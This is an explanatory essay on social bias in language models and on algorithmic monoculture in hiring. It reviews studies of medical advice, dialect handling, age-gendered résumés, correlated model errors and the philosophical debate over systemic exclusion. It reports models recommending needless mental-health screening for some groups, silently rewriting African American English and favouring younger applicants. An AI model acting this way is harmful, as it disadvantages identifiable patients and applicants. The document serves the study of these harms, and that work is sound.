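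The decision test makes small preferences look large because the model must assign one workshop to Julia and the other to Ben, so even a slight association can decide the result. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, the bias was much smaller, and the model agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science. The prompts also contained no information about Julia's or Ben's qualifications. In their name audit, Vohra and Ravikiran gave newer models full applications to rank and found no significant gap, perhaps because the models had relevant facts to use or were newer.

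Bai and colleagues also found that a one-unit rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. This figure probably overstates how well associations predict ordinary decisions. GPT-4 completed the association and decision tests in a single prompt, so its first answer could influence its second, and the two tests covered the same stereotypes.

The victims of this kind of bias are harder to identify than rejected applicants. If a chatbot suggests the humanities to women slightly more often than to men, each woman still gets reasonable advice and can ignore it. The pattern appears only across many conversations, which the developer can examine but a user can't.

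### The same patient under different labels

In medicine, researchers can keep the symptoms the same and change only the patient's description. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared once without a label and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "high-income", "unhoused" or "transgender". The models decided how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess their mental health.

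The differences were largest for mental health, where all nine models treated some groups differently from the unlabelled patient. Only two models showed significant differences in urgency, of about 3%.

The researchers later expanded the study to 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the hospital's summary of the expanded study, says the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often recommended no further tests for low-income ones. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients.

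*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 500 cases and found that GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. However, more capable models are not always more biased. The 2024 study found no relation between a model's size and its bias.

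The disparity found in a more specialised product was limited to mental-health screening. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American physicians use daily. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across 100 cases and 20 sociodemographic labels. But it recommended mental-health screening for 78% to 87% of patients labelled homeless and 47% of those labelled Black transgender women, compared with 9% of patients without a label.

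Some of these differences could have a medical reason, since homelessness affects whether a patient can recover safely after discharge and often accompanies mental illness. Homelessness is also not usually a protected trait. A rule that sends every gay patient with a sprained ankle for a mental-health assessment is much harder to defend, and Omar et al. found nothing in clinical guidelines to support the differences. An unnecessary assessment can also harm patients by delaying treatment and leading them to believe that the hospital regards their identity as a disorder.

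The bias also varies by country and model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One of them, Qwen, estimated that women needed less pain medication than men.

If a doctor follows such advice, the harm falls on an identifiable patient. Like a job applicant, that patient can't make the comparison that would reveal the bias. But a doctor reviewing the case has a better chance of noticing a mistake than a recruiter with hundreds of applications. The studies tested what models recommend and did not track what doctors did with the recommendations.

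### Poorer answers and unwanted corrections

Most research on unequal service concerns dialect, and much of it tested older models. Kondapally and colleagues describe an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues in which native speakers wrote informal prompts in ten varieties of English. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave poorer answers to prompts in some varieties, partly because they understood them less well. This problem may shrink as models improve, since Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models process African American English better.

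Models that understood African American English better could still serve its speakers badly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that models rewrite text in the dialect as standard English without telling the user. It cites studies in which Black users found this hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used the dialect. Making models reply in whatever dialect they receive would therefore not be enough to remove the harm.

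Dialect can also affect whether a user's words stay online. In Törnberg's study, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to label a message toxic if it was in African American English than if the same message was in standard English, by 9 percentage points on average. A platform that removed every message such a model labelled toxic would remove about 90 more of every 1,000 messages in African American English, and each removal would harm an identifiable writer.

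### A younger woman and an older man

Portrayal differs from all these cases because it can harm a group without any decision about a real person. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines a stereotype that can be checked against facts, that women are younger than men. American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and nine language models also associated women with younger ages.

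The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

ChatGPT next scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores than younger ones, and the difference was larger for men. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

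The full sequence shows how a model can invent a disadvantage and then penalise it, though the penalty was tiny. In one of the researchers' analyses, each year of age added about 0.04 points, so a gap of 1.6 years would lower a woman's score by less than a tenth of a point out of 100. A real applicant would also correct a résumé that gave the wrong age or left out a year of work. The invented women matter mainly as a portrayal, because nobody has a reason to correct their résumés.

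Similar portrayals occur in medical teaching material, where reasoning models that write example patients often over-represent particular racial groups or one sex for common diseases. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* quotes the researchers' warning that this could narrow doctors' assumptions about who gets a disease. The researchers also suggest that the models may be writing a typical case each time instead of a representative sample. Even then, a student who reads a hundred such cases could form the same narrow assumptions.

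### From a repeated stereotype to a group's standing

The argument that such portrayals cause a collective harm, one beyond the sum of its members' losses, has four premises:

1. Models repeat a stereotype to a large number of people.
2. Some of those people absorb it.
3. Their expectations change, and text written by models enters the training data of later models, so the stereotype becomes more common.
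4. The group's standing in society falls, which also affects members who have never used a model.

The first premise has good experimental support. In the résumé study, a widely used model repeated an inaccurate stereotype thousands of times, and according to the study, more than 400 million people used ChatGPT each week. The studies of dialect and word association show that models have many other stereotypes, although a hidden association harms nobody until it affects what the model writes or decides.

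The second premise has some support, mostly from research that didn't involve language models. Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned 459 Americans to search Google for images of occupations or of unrelated things such as apples, then asked them to estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Participants who had picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had picked a picture of a man for the same occupation.

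That figure exaggerates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose them and their own beliefs influenced the choice. Control participants, who saw no such pictures, guessed ages 2.15 years younger for occupations they considered female. The gap was 0.84 years wider among participants who had searched for the occupations, and this difference is a better estimate of the pictures' effect. Even so, it does not isolate the effect of exposure, because it compares a gap based on beliefs about occupations with one based on the pictures participants chose.

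The study also reports that people prefer to hire younger women and older men. But the main correlation behind this finding comes from the control group, so it shows an existing preference rather than one the images caused. The experiment measured beliefs right after the search, so it cannot show whether the change lasted a week.

The recommendation letters in the experiments by Bohren and colleagues provide evidence about language models themselves. The letters changed managers' judgments, but only of the candidate they were assessing. The managers' view of women in general may have stayed the same.

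The third premise contains two claims, both largely conjecture. The claim about expectations needs evidence that small, immediate changes in belief last and spread to other people. The claim about training data has a plausible mechanism. Researchers and companies use models to label text, and Törnberg warns that biased labels can enter the datasets that later research and decisions rely on. None of the studies described here trained a new model on such data to see whether its bias grew.

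Developers also intervene between one model and the next, so a bias in the data does not necessarily reach the finished product. Gao and colleagues found that the preference for white names in GPT-3.5-turbo had disappeared or reversed in the later models they tested. Biases also do not have to come from earlier text, since Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new ones through exploration. A loop through training data is therefore not inevitable, and it is not the only way for bias to persist.

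No experiment directly supports the fourth premise. Solène Delecourt, who co-wrote the age study, tells Walsh in an article for the University of California that distorted portrayals "could be widening gaps in the labor market". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lists large-scale discrimination among the effects that could "fundamentally change the fabric of society". Both concerns are reasonable, but neither source measures a fall in any group's standing.

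Guilbeault and colleagues cite some contrary research, which found that gender stereotypes in online text declined over the last century and that employers in many industries increasingly favoured women. This shows that a stereotype can weaken even while films, adverts and books keep repeating it, but most of that change came before language models, so it isn't evidence that the models are harmless.

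Several findings would show that the chain is weak. If people who read model-written stories held the same beliefs a month later as people who read human-written ones, the second premise would fail where model text replaces human text. The comparison is with human writing because a model that replaces an equally stereotyped article adds nothing new. If bias did not grow across successive models trained on more and more model-written text, the loop through training data would be unimportant in practice. And if a group's pay and hiring changed the same way in occupations that rely heavily on models as in similar occupations that don't, the last premise would be much weaker.

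People who object to demeaning portrayals regardless of their effects need only the first premise, but they still have to decide how demeaning a portrayal must be to count. An invented résumé that makes a woman 1.6 years too young is a much weaker example than a model associating a speaker with the words "dirty" and "lazy" because of their dialect.

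## Whether shared models reject the same people everywhere

A job seeker rejected by mistake can apply to another employer, but this helps only if that employer is unlikely to make the same mistake. The man rejected by forty employers had no such protection, because they all relied on the same model.

Suppose the same people apply to five employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. If the employers decide independently, the share of people rejected by all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five use the same screen, they reject the same people, and the share is 40%. If three use one screen and two use another, unrelated one, the share is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

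The average applicant receives two rejections in each case, so a shared screen concentrates rejections on fewer people without making employers stricter. Researchers call it systemic rejection or systemic exclusion when every organisation a person applies to rejects them. It can result from algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

### From identical algorithms to similar ones

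Kleinberg and Raghavan gave monoculture its first formal treatment in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The name comes from farming, where a region that grows a single crop can lose all of it to one disease. Their main result was that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one employer using it alone. When employers judge separately, one can still notice a good candidate whom another underrates, but a shared algorithm underrates that candidate for all of them.

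Later work suggests that this loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of market the paper models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared algorithm can match or beat several different algorithms if it combines their judgements. But total welfare can be high even when the same people are rejected every time.

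Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the people being judged, and to systems that are similar without being identical. They measured how far failures fall on the same people:

homogenisation = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed people independently)

For the five employers with one identical screen, this is 0.40 / 0.0102, or about 39. For independent employers it is 1.

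The researchers then tested whether systems that share components produce more homogeneous outcomes. Sharing training data generally had this effect. Models that learned from the same loan or census records tended to fail the same people more often than models that learned from separate samples of those records. Sharing a pre-trained model gave mixed results. In a test with photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared pre-trained model produced less homogeneous outcomes than models trained from scratch. Leaving the shared model unchanged and adding only a simple classifier produced more homogeneous outcomes than retraining all of it.

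In the census data, homogenisation was clearly higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. A set of systems can therefore repeatedly fail the same person without concentrating failures in one racial group, so systemic rejection is not always discrimination.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by choosing different language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models to see how different they are. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong.

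On one public leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten answers to choose from, the average was 42%, against about 13% by chance. The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of exam questions.

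More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In the researchers' statistical analysis of the first leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. An employer who switches from one leading developer's model to another's may therefore get many of the same errors.

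Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. Models from different companies deviated from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of roughly 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because a person who rated a résumé too harshly would make every model seem too generous.

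*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### A simulated job market

To estimate the effect on applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated markets of up to 20 employers choosing from 60 real résumés. Each employer ranked all the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, expected if each employer had picked applicants at random.

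If all 20 employers had used one model, the same three quarters of applicants would have been rejected by all of them. Using a variety of models therefore prevented most systemic rejection, but still left far more than independent decisions would have produced. The rate of systemic rejection was somewhat higher when employers used only the latest model from each of five developers than when they used a random mix.

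These results depend on strong assumptions. Every employer in a given market was filling the same job, so a résumé from the wrong field should be rejected everywhere. The 0.3% benchmark assumes that employers choose at random, which no sensible employer does. And because applicants didn't have to accept just one job, the same popular applicants could take interview places at all 20 companies.

A second simulation dropped that last assumption. It had 60 applicants and 30 employers with one vacancy each, and employers moved down their lists if their first choice took another job. At least 30 applicants would be left without a job under any algorithm, so a shared model mainly changed which applicants those were and what they could do about it.

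Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, because the applicants human raters thought best were less likely to be hired. They did best with the latest models, which make similar errors but fewer of them. But applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when employers shared a single model, because those it ranked highly had many offers to choose from.

The number of applications a person sent also mattered less under a single model. When employers chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. When they all used the same model, sending 30 only doubled the chance. This helps people who have no time to apply widely, but people the model ranks low gain little by applying to more jobs.

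### Newer models and older applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) measured systemic exclusion in ten open models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. They generated 760 pairs of applicants for vacancies in 76 occupations and asked each model whom to interview. They changed one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age, which gave eight versions of each pair. They repeated every question 20 times.

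An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model independently had a 50% chance of doing this to a given applicant, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded. The actual rate was 17.3%.

The researchers also tested each model's base version, from before the further training that turns it into an assistant. The base versions excluded only 5.6%, but their choices had less to do with the applicants' skills, degrees and job titles, so the lower figure doesn't suggest they would be fairer recruiters. The finished models agreed with each other more, probably because they were better at matching qualifications to the vacancy, and mostly not because of race, sex or age.

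Age was the exception, with all ten finished models choosing older applicants less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Systemic exclusion averaged 20.1% for applicants whose graduation year put them between 45 and 58, and 14.5% for those between 22 and 35. The profiles were otherwise the same, so qualifications can't explain the difference.

This finding covers age, which the name audits did not vary. As with the dialect penalty, models from different developers were biased in the same direction. For race and sex, the finished models mostly showed either no clear preference or a preference for Black and female applicants, as in other recent audits.

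The further training seems to have strengthened the age bias, which was more negative in eight of the ten finished models than in their base versions. In Olmo, a model whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the penalty for older applicants doubled from 5 to 10 points in the stage where the model learns to imitate example answers, and barely changed afterwards. That stage also did the most to make the model respond to qualifications.

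The 17.3% figure means little by itself because the overall level of exclusion changed with the question the models were asked. When Bone and colleagues asked them to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates ranged from 47% to 55% across the eight groups, with older applicants again worse off. The researchers also used models small enough to run on a single graphics card and gave them a few lines about each applicant instead of a full résumé.

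### How much agreement to expect

All these comparisons need a baseline estimate of how often independent decision-makers would agree. The simple calculation for the five employers does not account for some applicants being better qualified than others. Suppose the employers still share no algorithm, but each rejects 10% of the stronger half of applicants and 70% of the weaker half, which is still 40% overall. Then 17% of the weaker half (0.7⁵) and almost nobody from the stronger half would receive five rejections. That is 8.4% of all applicants, about eight times the original 1%, only because the employers noticed the same qualifications.

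Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to earlier measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They were partly revising their own work, since Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan had helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture.

They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which predicts each answer from the ability of the model and the difficulty of the question:

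probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

Here *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is higher for easier questions, *aᵢ* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Only agreement beyond this prediction counts as evidence of monoculture. On the leaderboard where models had shared 60% of their errors, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

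The new baseline infers that a question is hard only from the number of models that get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will therefore classify the affected questions as hard and miss the monoculture. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone and finding almost no excess agreement. The excess agreement reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent.

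Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right for the first leaderboard. The evidence was clearer for the second, which had a wider range of models. Its models clustered more by family and maker than by strength in particular subjects, so the researchers conclude that some monoculture is real.

They did not reanalyse the résumé ratings, but the same problem applies, with an applicant's suitability in place of a question's difficulty. The 20% who got no interviews in the simulated market might have been poorly suited to the job, or the models might have misjudged them in the same way. Their prospects would be equally poor in either case, but switching to a different model would help only those who were misjudged. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would need evidence from outside the models, such as how well similar people later performed at work. The age comparison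 largely avoids this problem, because it gives the same applicant two different ages.

### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines real job seekers rather than simulations, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 mostly large employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the study but could not block the findings.

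Pymetrics assessed applicants with 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. It did not use language models or read résumés. For each client, the company trained a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation. The researchers count these as rejections because a position attracted about 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at those without a recommendation.

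The company stored each person's results for 330 days and reused them for further applications. If someone applied to several clients in that time, different classifiers therefore assessed them on largely the same evidence. In 42 cases, different employers shared a classifier, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other, though few people applied to both.

The researchers compared two rates for people who applied to *k* positions:

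observed rate = (applicants with no recommendation) / (all applicants to *k* positions)

baseline rate = (1 − *s₁*) × (1 − *s₂*) × … × (1 − *sₖ*)

In the second formula, *s₁* is the share of applicants recommended for the first position, *s₂* the share for the second, and so on. If 70%, 60% and 50% of applicants are recommended for three positions, the baseline is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%. Because people applied to different positions, the researchers calculated the baseline for each person's set and averaged the results.

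The observed rate of rejection from every position was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% (roughly 3,600) were recommended for none of them. Four independent screens with the average rejection rate would have rejected about 3% (roughly 1,100) from all four.

Of those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If the screens had been independent and each had rejected applicants at the average rate, almost nobody would have been rejected all ten times. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. And 84% of all applicants applied to just one position, so repeated rejection can't be measured for them.

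### The comparison with ordinary employers

Bommasani and colleagues made the same calculation for the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, and the results were close to the baseline. Among invented applicants with two applications, for example, 58.2% heard from neither employer, compared with a baseline of 57.7%. The researchers suggest that repeated rejection beyond the baseline may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

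This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had few weak candidates to agree on. Real applicants differ much more, and real recruiters might reject the same ones without any shared algorithm, as in the example where five independent employers all rejected the same 8.4% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicant quality. Their data show that the same people kept failing, but not how much of this was due to the vendor.

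Repeated rejection was not rare without a common vendor either. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, 3.2% of the fictitious applicants with ten applications got no response to any of them. That is close to the 4% at pymetrics, but the reason was different. Each employer ignored about three quarters of the applications it received.

### Whether applying more widely helps

An algorithm produces the same output for the same input, so the researchers could also find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its classifiers and got results for 939 people and 495 classifiers. Every applicant would have been recommended by some of the classifiers, and the least successful by 52, or 11%.

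A person wouldn't realistically apply for all 495 jobs, many of which are in other countries or professions, so the researchers limited each person to the classifiers they had faced and any others that shared at least one applicant with those. This set contained 145 classifiers on average. The researchers then drew applications from it at random. It took 25 applications before fewer than one person in 1,000 was rejected by all of them, compared with 10 if the classifiers had been independent.

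So pymetrics did not shut anyone out completely, but it made runs of rejections longer. The people in the data had sent an average of 1.24 applications through it, far fewer than 25. A recommendation only put them in the pool that a recruiter might look at, so getting an interview would have taken even more applications.

### Racial gaps that disappear in the total

In the same records, combining all positions can hide disparate impact. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, and the company's researchers had earlier reported no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

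Gaps at separate positions can cancel out in such a total. Suppose a model screens 100 white and 100 Black applicants for each of two positions. For the first, it recommends 60 white and 40 Black applicants, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.67. For the second, it recommends 50 white and 60 Black applicants. Across both positions, it recommends 110 white and 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91, which hides the gap at the first position.

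Bommasani and colleagues therefore examined each position separately, looking for ratios below 0.8 that were statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. They found such ratios for Black applicants at 82 of 772 positions (10.62%), for Asian applicants at 47 of 883 (5.32%), and for white applicants at under 0.5% of positions.

The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications. These counts include only people who stated their race, about 40% of all applicants, so the true numbers are probably higher.

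Pymetrics did not ask for a name or a race in its games, so an audit that changed only the name would have found no disparities. The company also tried to remove disparities from every classifier before using it. The disparities alone don't prove that any employer broke the law.

Monoculture is not an obvious cause of these gaps. Nearly 90% of the positions did not meet the test for adverse impact on Black applicants, so the vendor was not copying one racial bias into every job. An overall average would miss this kind of discrimination however many companies had built the classifiers, but this problem matters more for a vendor with many clients because it has more positions to average together. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring algorithms appears to allow vendors to pool data from several employers.

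### From games to language models

The pymetrics results don't show how often general-purpose models would cause systemic rejection, but some differences suggest the rate would be higher. Pymetrics trained a separate classifier for each role on data from the client's own staff, so its classifiers varied somewhat. Employers that use a general-purpose model often share one model and change only its instructions. In the 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, shared models led to more homogeneous outcomes when developers left them unchanged than when they retrained them, but nobody has tested whether changing only the instructions also leads to more homogeneous outcomes than retraining.

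Other differences suggest a lower rate. A pymetrics applicant had to keep the same game results for 330 days, but an applicant screened by a language model can rewrite their résumé for every job. The name audits also found that language models change their decisions for trivial reasons, so a borderline applicant rejected by one employer may be accepted by the next.

There is better evidence about which groups would be harmed. If employers used a mix of models like the ten that Bone and colleagues tested, older applicants would face the same disadvantage at one employer after another, even though the models came from different developers.

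## Whether being rejected everywhere by one model is a separate wrong

A hiring model might mark down every résumé laid out in two columns because the few people in its training data who used that layout happened to do badly at work. If one employer uses the model, a good applicant with such a résumé loses one opportunity and applies elsewhere. The same applicant is rejected everywhere if every employer uses it. Discrimination law doesn't cover either case, since page layout is not a protected trait, but being rejected everywhere still seems wrong in a way that a single rejection does not.

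The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that being rejected everywhere by one model is a separate wrong. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan call this the most prominent objection to monoculture, but argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it fails. If Creel and Hellman are right, a shared model can wrong people even when no protected group does worse on average.

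### From one bad rule to a closed market

Creel and Hellman first consider a single employer that chooses staff by a useless rule. The employer defeats its own purposes, but it has no general duty to applicants to pursue those purposes well. An employer can still wrong applicants by using a bad rule, for example if it promised to use different criteria or if the rule depends on race. But the wrong is then the broken promise or the racial discrimination, and the arbitrariness of the rule adds nothing to it.

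Creel and Hellman next argue that when many employers apply the same rule, or use different models trained on the same data, anyone the rule misjudges loses a large share of the available jobs. Work, credit and education are so important that a person shut out of one of them can demand a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and a sensible rule has only the weak one that it serves the employer. They doubt that this is enough when the exclusion is severe. In their view, many decisions can therefore add up to a wrong even if each was permissible by itself.

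In a 2022 paper co-written with Creel, Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to explain why such exclusion is harmful. Anderson holds that people in a just society must be able to relate to one another as equals. Someone whom every employer turns away can't choose an occupation or gain recognition for productive work. On this account, missing out on one job is not a harm of this kind, but losing access to all jobs is a severe one, and losing access to most may sometimes be enough. Bommasani and colleagues also concede that some people must go without work when applicants outnumber jobs, and that total exclusion is sometimes fair, as when a would-be lawyer hasn't passed the bar exam.

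### A system that people could reasonably reject

If every employer acted permissibly, it is unclear who committed the wrong. Creel's later version of the argument, in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan describe, avoids this problem by judging the system as a whole. It relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject the principles behind it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

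1. An applicant has a chance at a job only if a human being will consider the application.
2. When all employers use the same screen, some people have no such chance anywhere.
3. A feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce the number of people in this position, and not merely put different people in it.
4. Those people could therefore reasonably reject the shared screen.

Creel's preferred alternative is for each employer to add some randomness. Suppose ten strong applicants all apply to the same five employers, who can choose among ten equally accurate models. Each model wrongly screens out a different one of the ten applicants. If the employers share a model, one applicant fails all five screens. If each employer picks a model at random, there are still five wrongful rejections, but the chance that they all fall on one person is 1 in 10,000.

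Creel has continued to work on randomness, according to the abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. A 2024 paper argues that fair allocation of scarce resources by machine learning often requires randomness. A 2025 paper gives a reason for more caution about relying on a set of equally good models. When qualified candidates outnumber places, many different allocations are equally good, and the available models may not reflect all of them.

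### What the argument adds to discrimination

Creel argues that the harms of monoculture cannot be reduced to discrimination. MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), the announcement of her 2025 talk there, raises the question of whether the unfairness of repeatedly excluding a few people must "depend on correlation with bias". If it need not, the applicant with the two-column résumé has a legitimate complaint even though the model does not discriminate.

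When a model does discriminate, the first step of the original argument is unnecessary, because an employer who rejects a man for his age wrongs him even if no other employer does the same. The argument instead gives a reason to care how the rejections are distributed. Forty men who each lose one job because of their age can all try elsewhere, but one man who loses forty jobs for that reason may have no options left. Both cases involve forty discriminatory decisions, but on the threshold account the second is much worse.

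Missing data could cause both repeated rejection and disparate impact. The Hamilton Project's *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025) warns that AI systems can fail to make any meaningful prediction about people whose data are missing, outdated or fragmented. Someone with few records could have this problem at many employers, even if each uses a different model. If such gaps are more common in one ethnic group, they may also cause disparate impact.

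### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reject the first premise of the contractualist argument. They argue that an applicant has a chance of getting a job before the screen, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that passing a screen can have some value even without a job offer, since an interview gives practice and confidence. But they think the main concern should be who gets the jobs.

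They therefore consider employers who rank all the candidates by algorithm and take turns hiring the best one still available. A candidate whom the first employer passes over may be the second employer's top remaining choice, even if both use the same ranking.

Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two employers with one job each. If the employers share a ranking, C comes last and gets no job in two of the six possible orders.

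If each employer has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. C gets no job if the first employer hires A and the second prefers B to C, or if the first hires B and the second prefers A to C. Two of the first employer's six rankings put A on top, and three of the second's put B above C, so the first case covers 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. The second case covers another six, so C gets no job in 12 of the 36 combinations, again one third.

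Peng and Garg (2023) had already made the general point in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the number of people without a job is fixed too, however many algorithms the employers use. Separate algorithms would leave fewer people jobless if employers hired everyone above a set score. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that this assumes extra jobs, and they see no reason to expect that using different algorithms would create them.

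The same reasoning applies to groups. With 100 candidates and 90 employers hiring one person each, ten candidates will be left over. Under a shared ranking, a group of ten will all be jobless only if they occupy the last ten places. Under separate rankings, they can all be jobless without being last in every ranking, because even a candidate who is second in every ranking gets nothing if each employer has a different favourite. If the rankings are random, every group of ten is equally likely to be left over, so the probability for a particular group is about 1 in 17 trillion, whether or not the employers share a ranking.

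### When the bias is known

Random rankings are a poor model of discrimination, and Hedden and Raghavan agree that the result can change when more is known about the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, employers who all use the same one are guaranteed to leave a whole group jobless. With separate algorithms, different groups may be ranked last, so that each still gets some jobs. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one guarantees that every group gets some jobs, while separate algorithms could still exclude a whole group by chance.

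They conclude that it is far from clear which system is riskier for groups. But a model is much more likely to have a consistent bias than to exclude every member of a sizeable group by accident, which would take an extraordinary coincidence.

Complete exclusion is also an unrealistic test, since most biases keep a group out of only some of the jobs it would otherwise get. As with the one-point gap, their effects add up when employers share the same bias but mostly cancel out when employers' biases run in random directions.

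Using several models therefore protects a group only to the extent that the models' biases differ. It would offer little protection against the age and dialect penalties that recent audits found in every model tested.

If two groups are equal in size and qualifications, and nobody yet knows which one a model favours, each can expect half the jobs whether or not employers share a model. Sharing a model therefore doesn't reduce the share of jobs a group can expect, but it can create a large gap between the groups where the biases of different models would have cancelled out.

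Hedden and Raghavan see one advantage in having a single ranking determine all the outcomes, because discrimination may then be easier to detect and eliminate than when outcomes depend on many rankings and the order in which employers hire.

To trace a person's repeated rejections to one model, somebody must first know that the employers share it. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies often reveal too little about their systems for outsiders to identify common components, and privacy rules can prevent researchers from following one person's applications across employers. A discriminatory pattern in a shared model may be easier to discover than the repeated exclusion of one individual, because measuring differences between groups doesn't require linking each person's results.

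### The same people next year

Even if shared and separate algorithms leave the same number of people jobless in any one year, a shared algorithm might leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer with a case in which separate algorithms do this. The first employer ranks the candidates A, B, C, and the second ranks them C, B, A. The employers hire A and C, so B is left jobless. The next year, the candidates' circumstances change so much that both rankings reverse, but the employers again hire A and C. If the employers had shared a ranking, a complete reversal would have changed who was left jobless.

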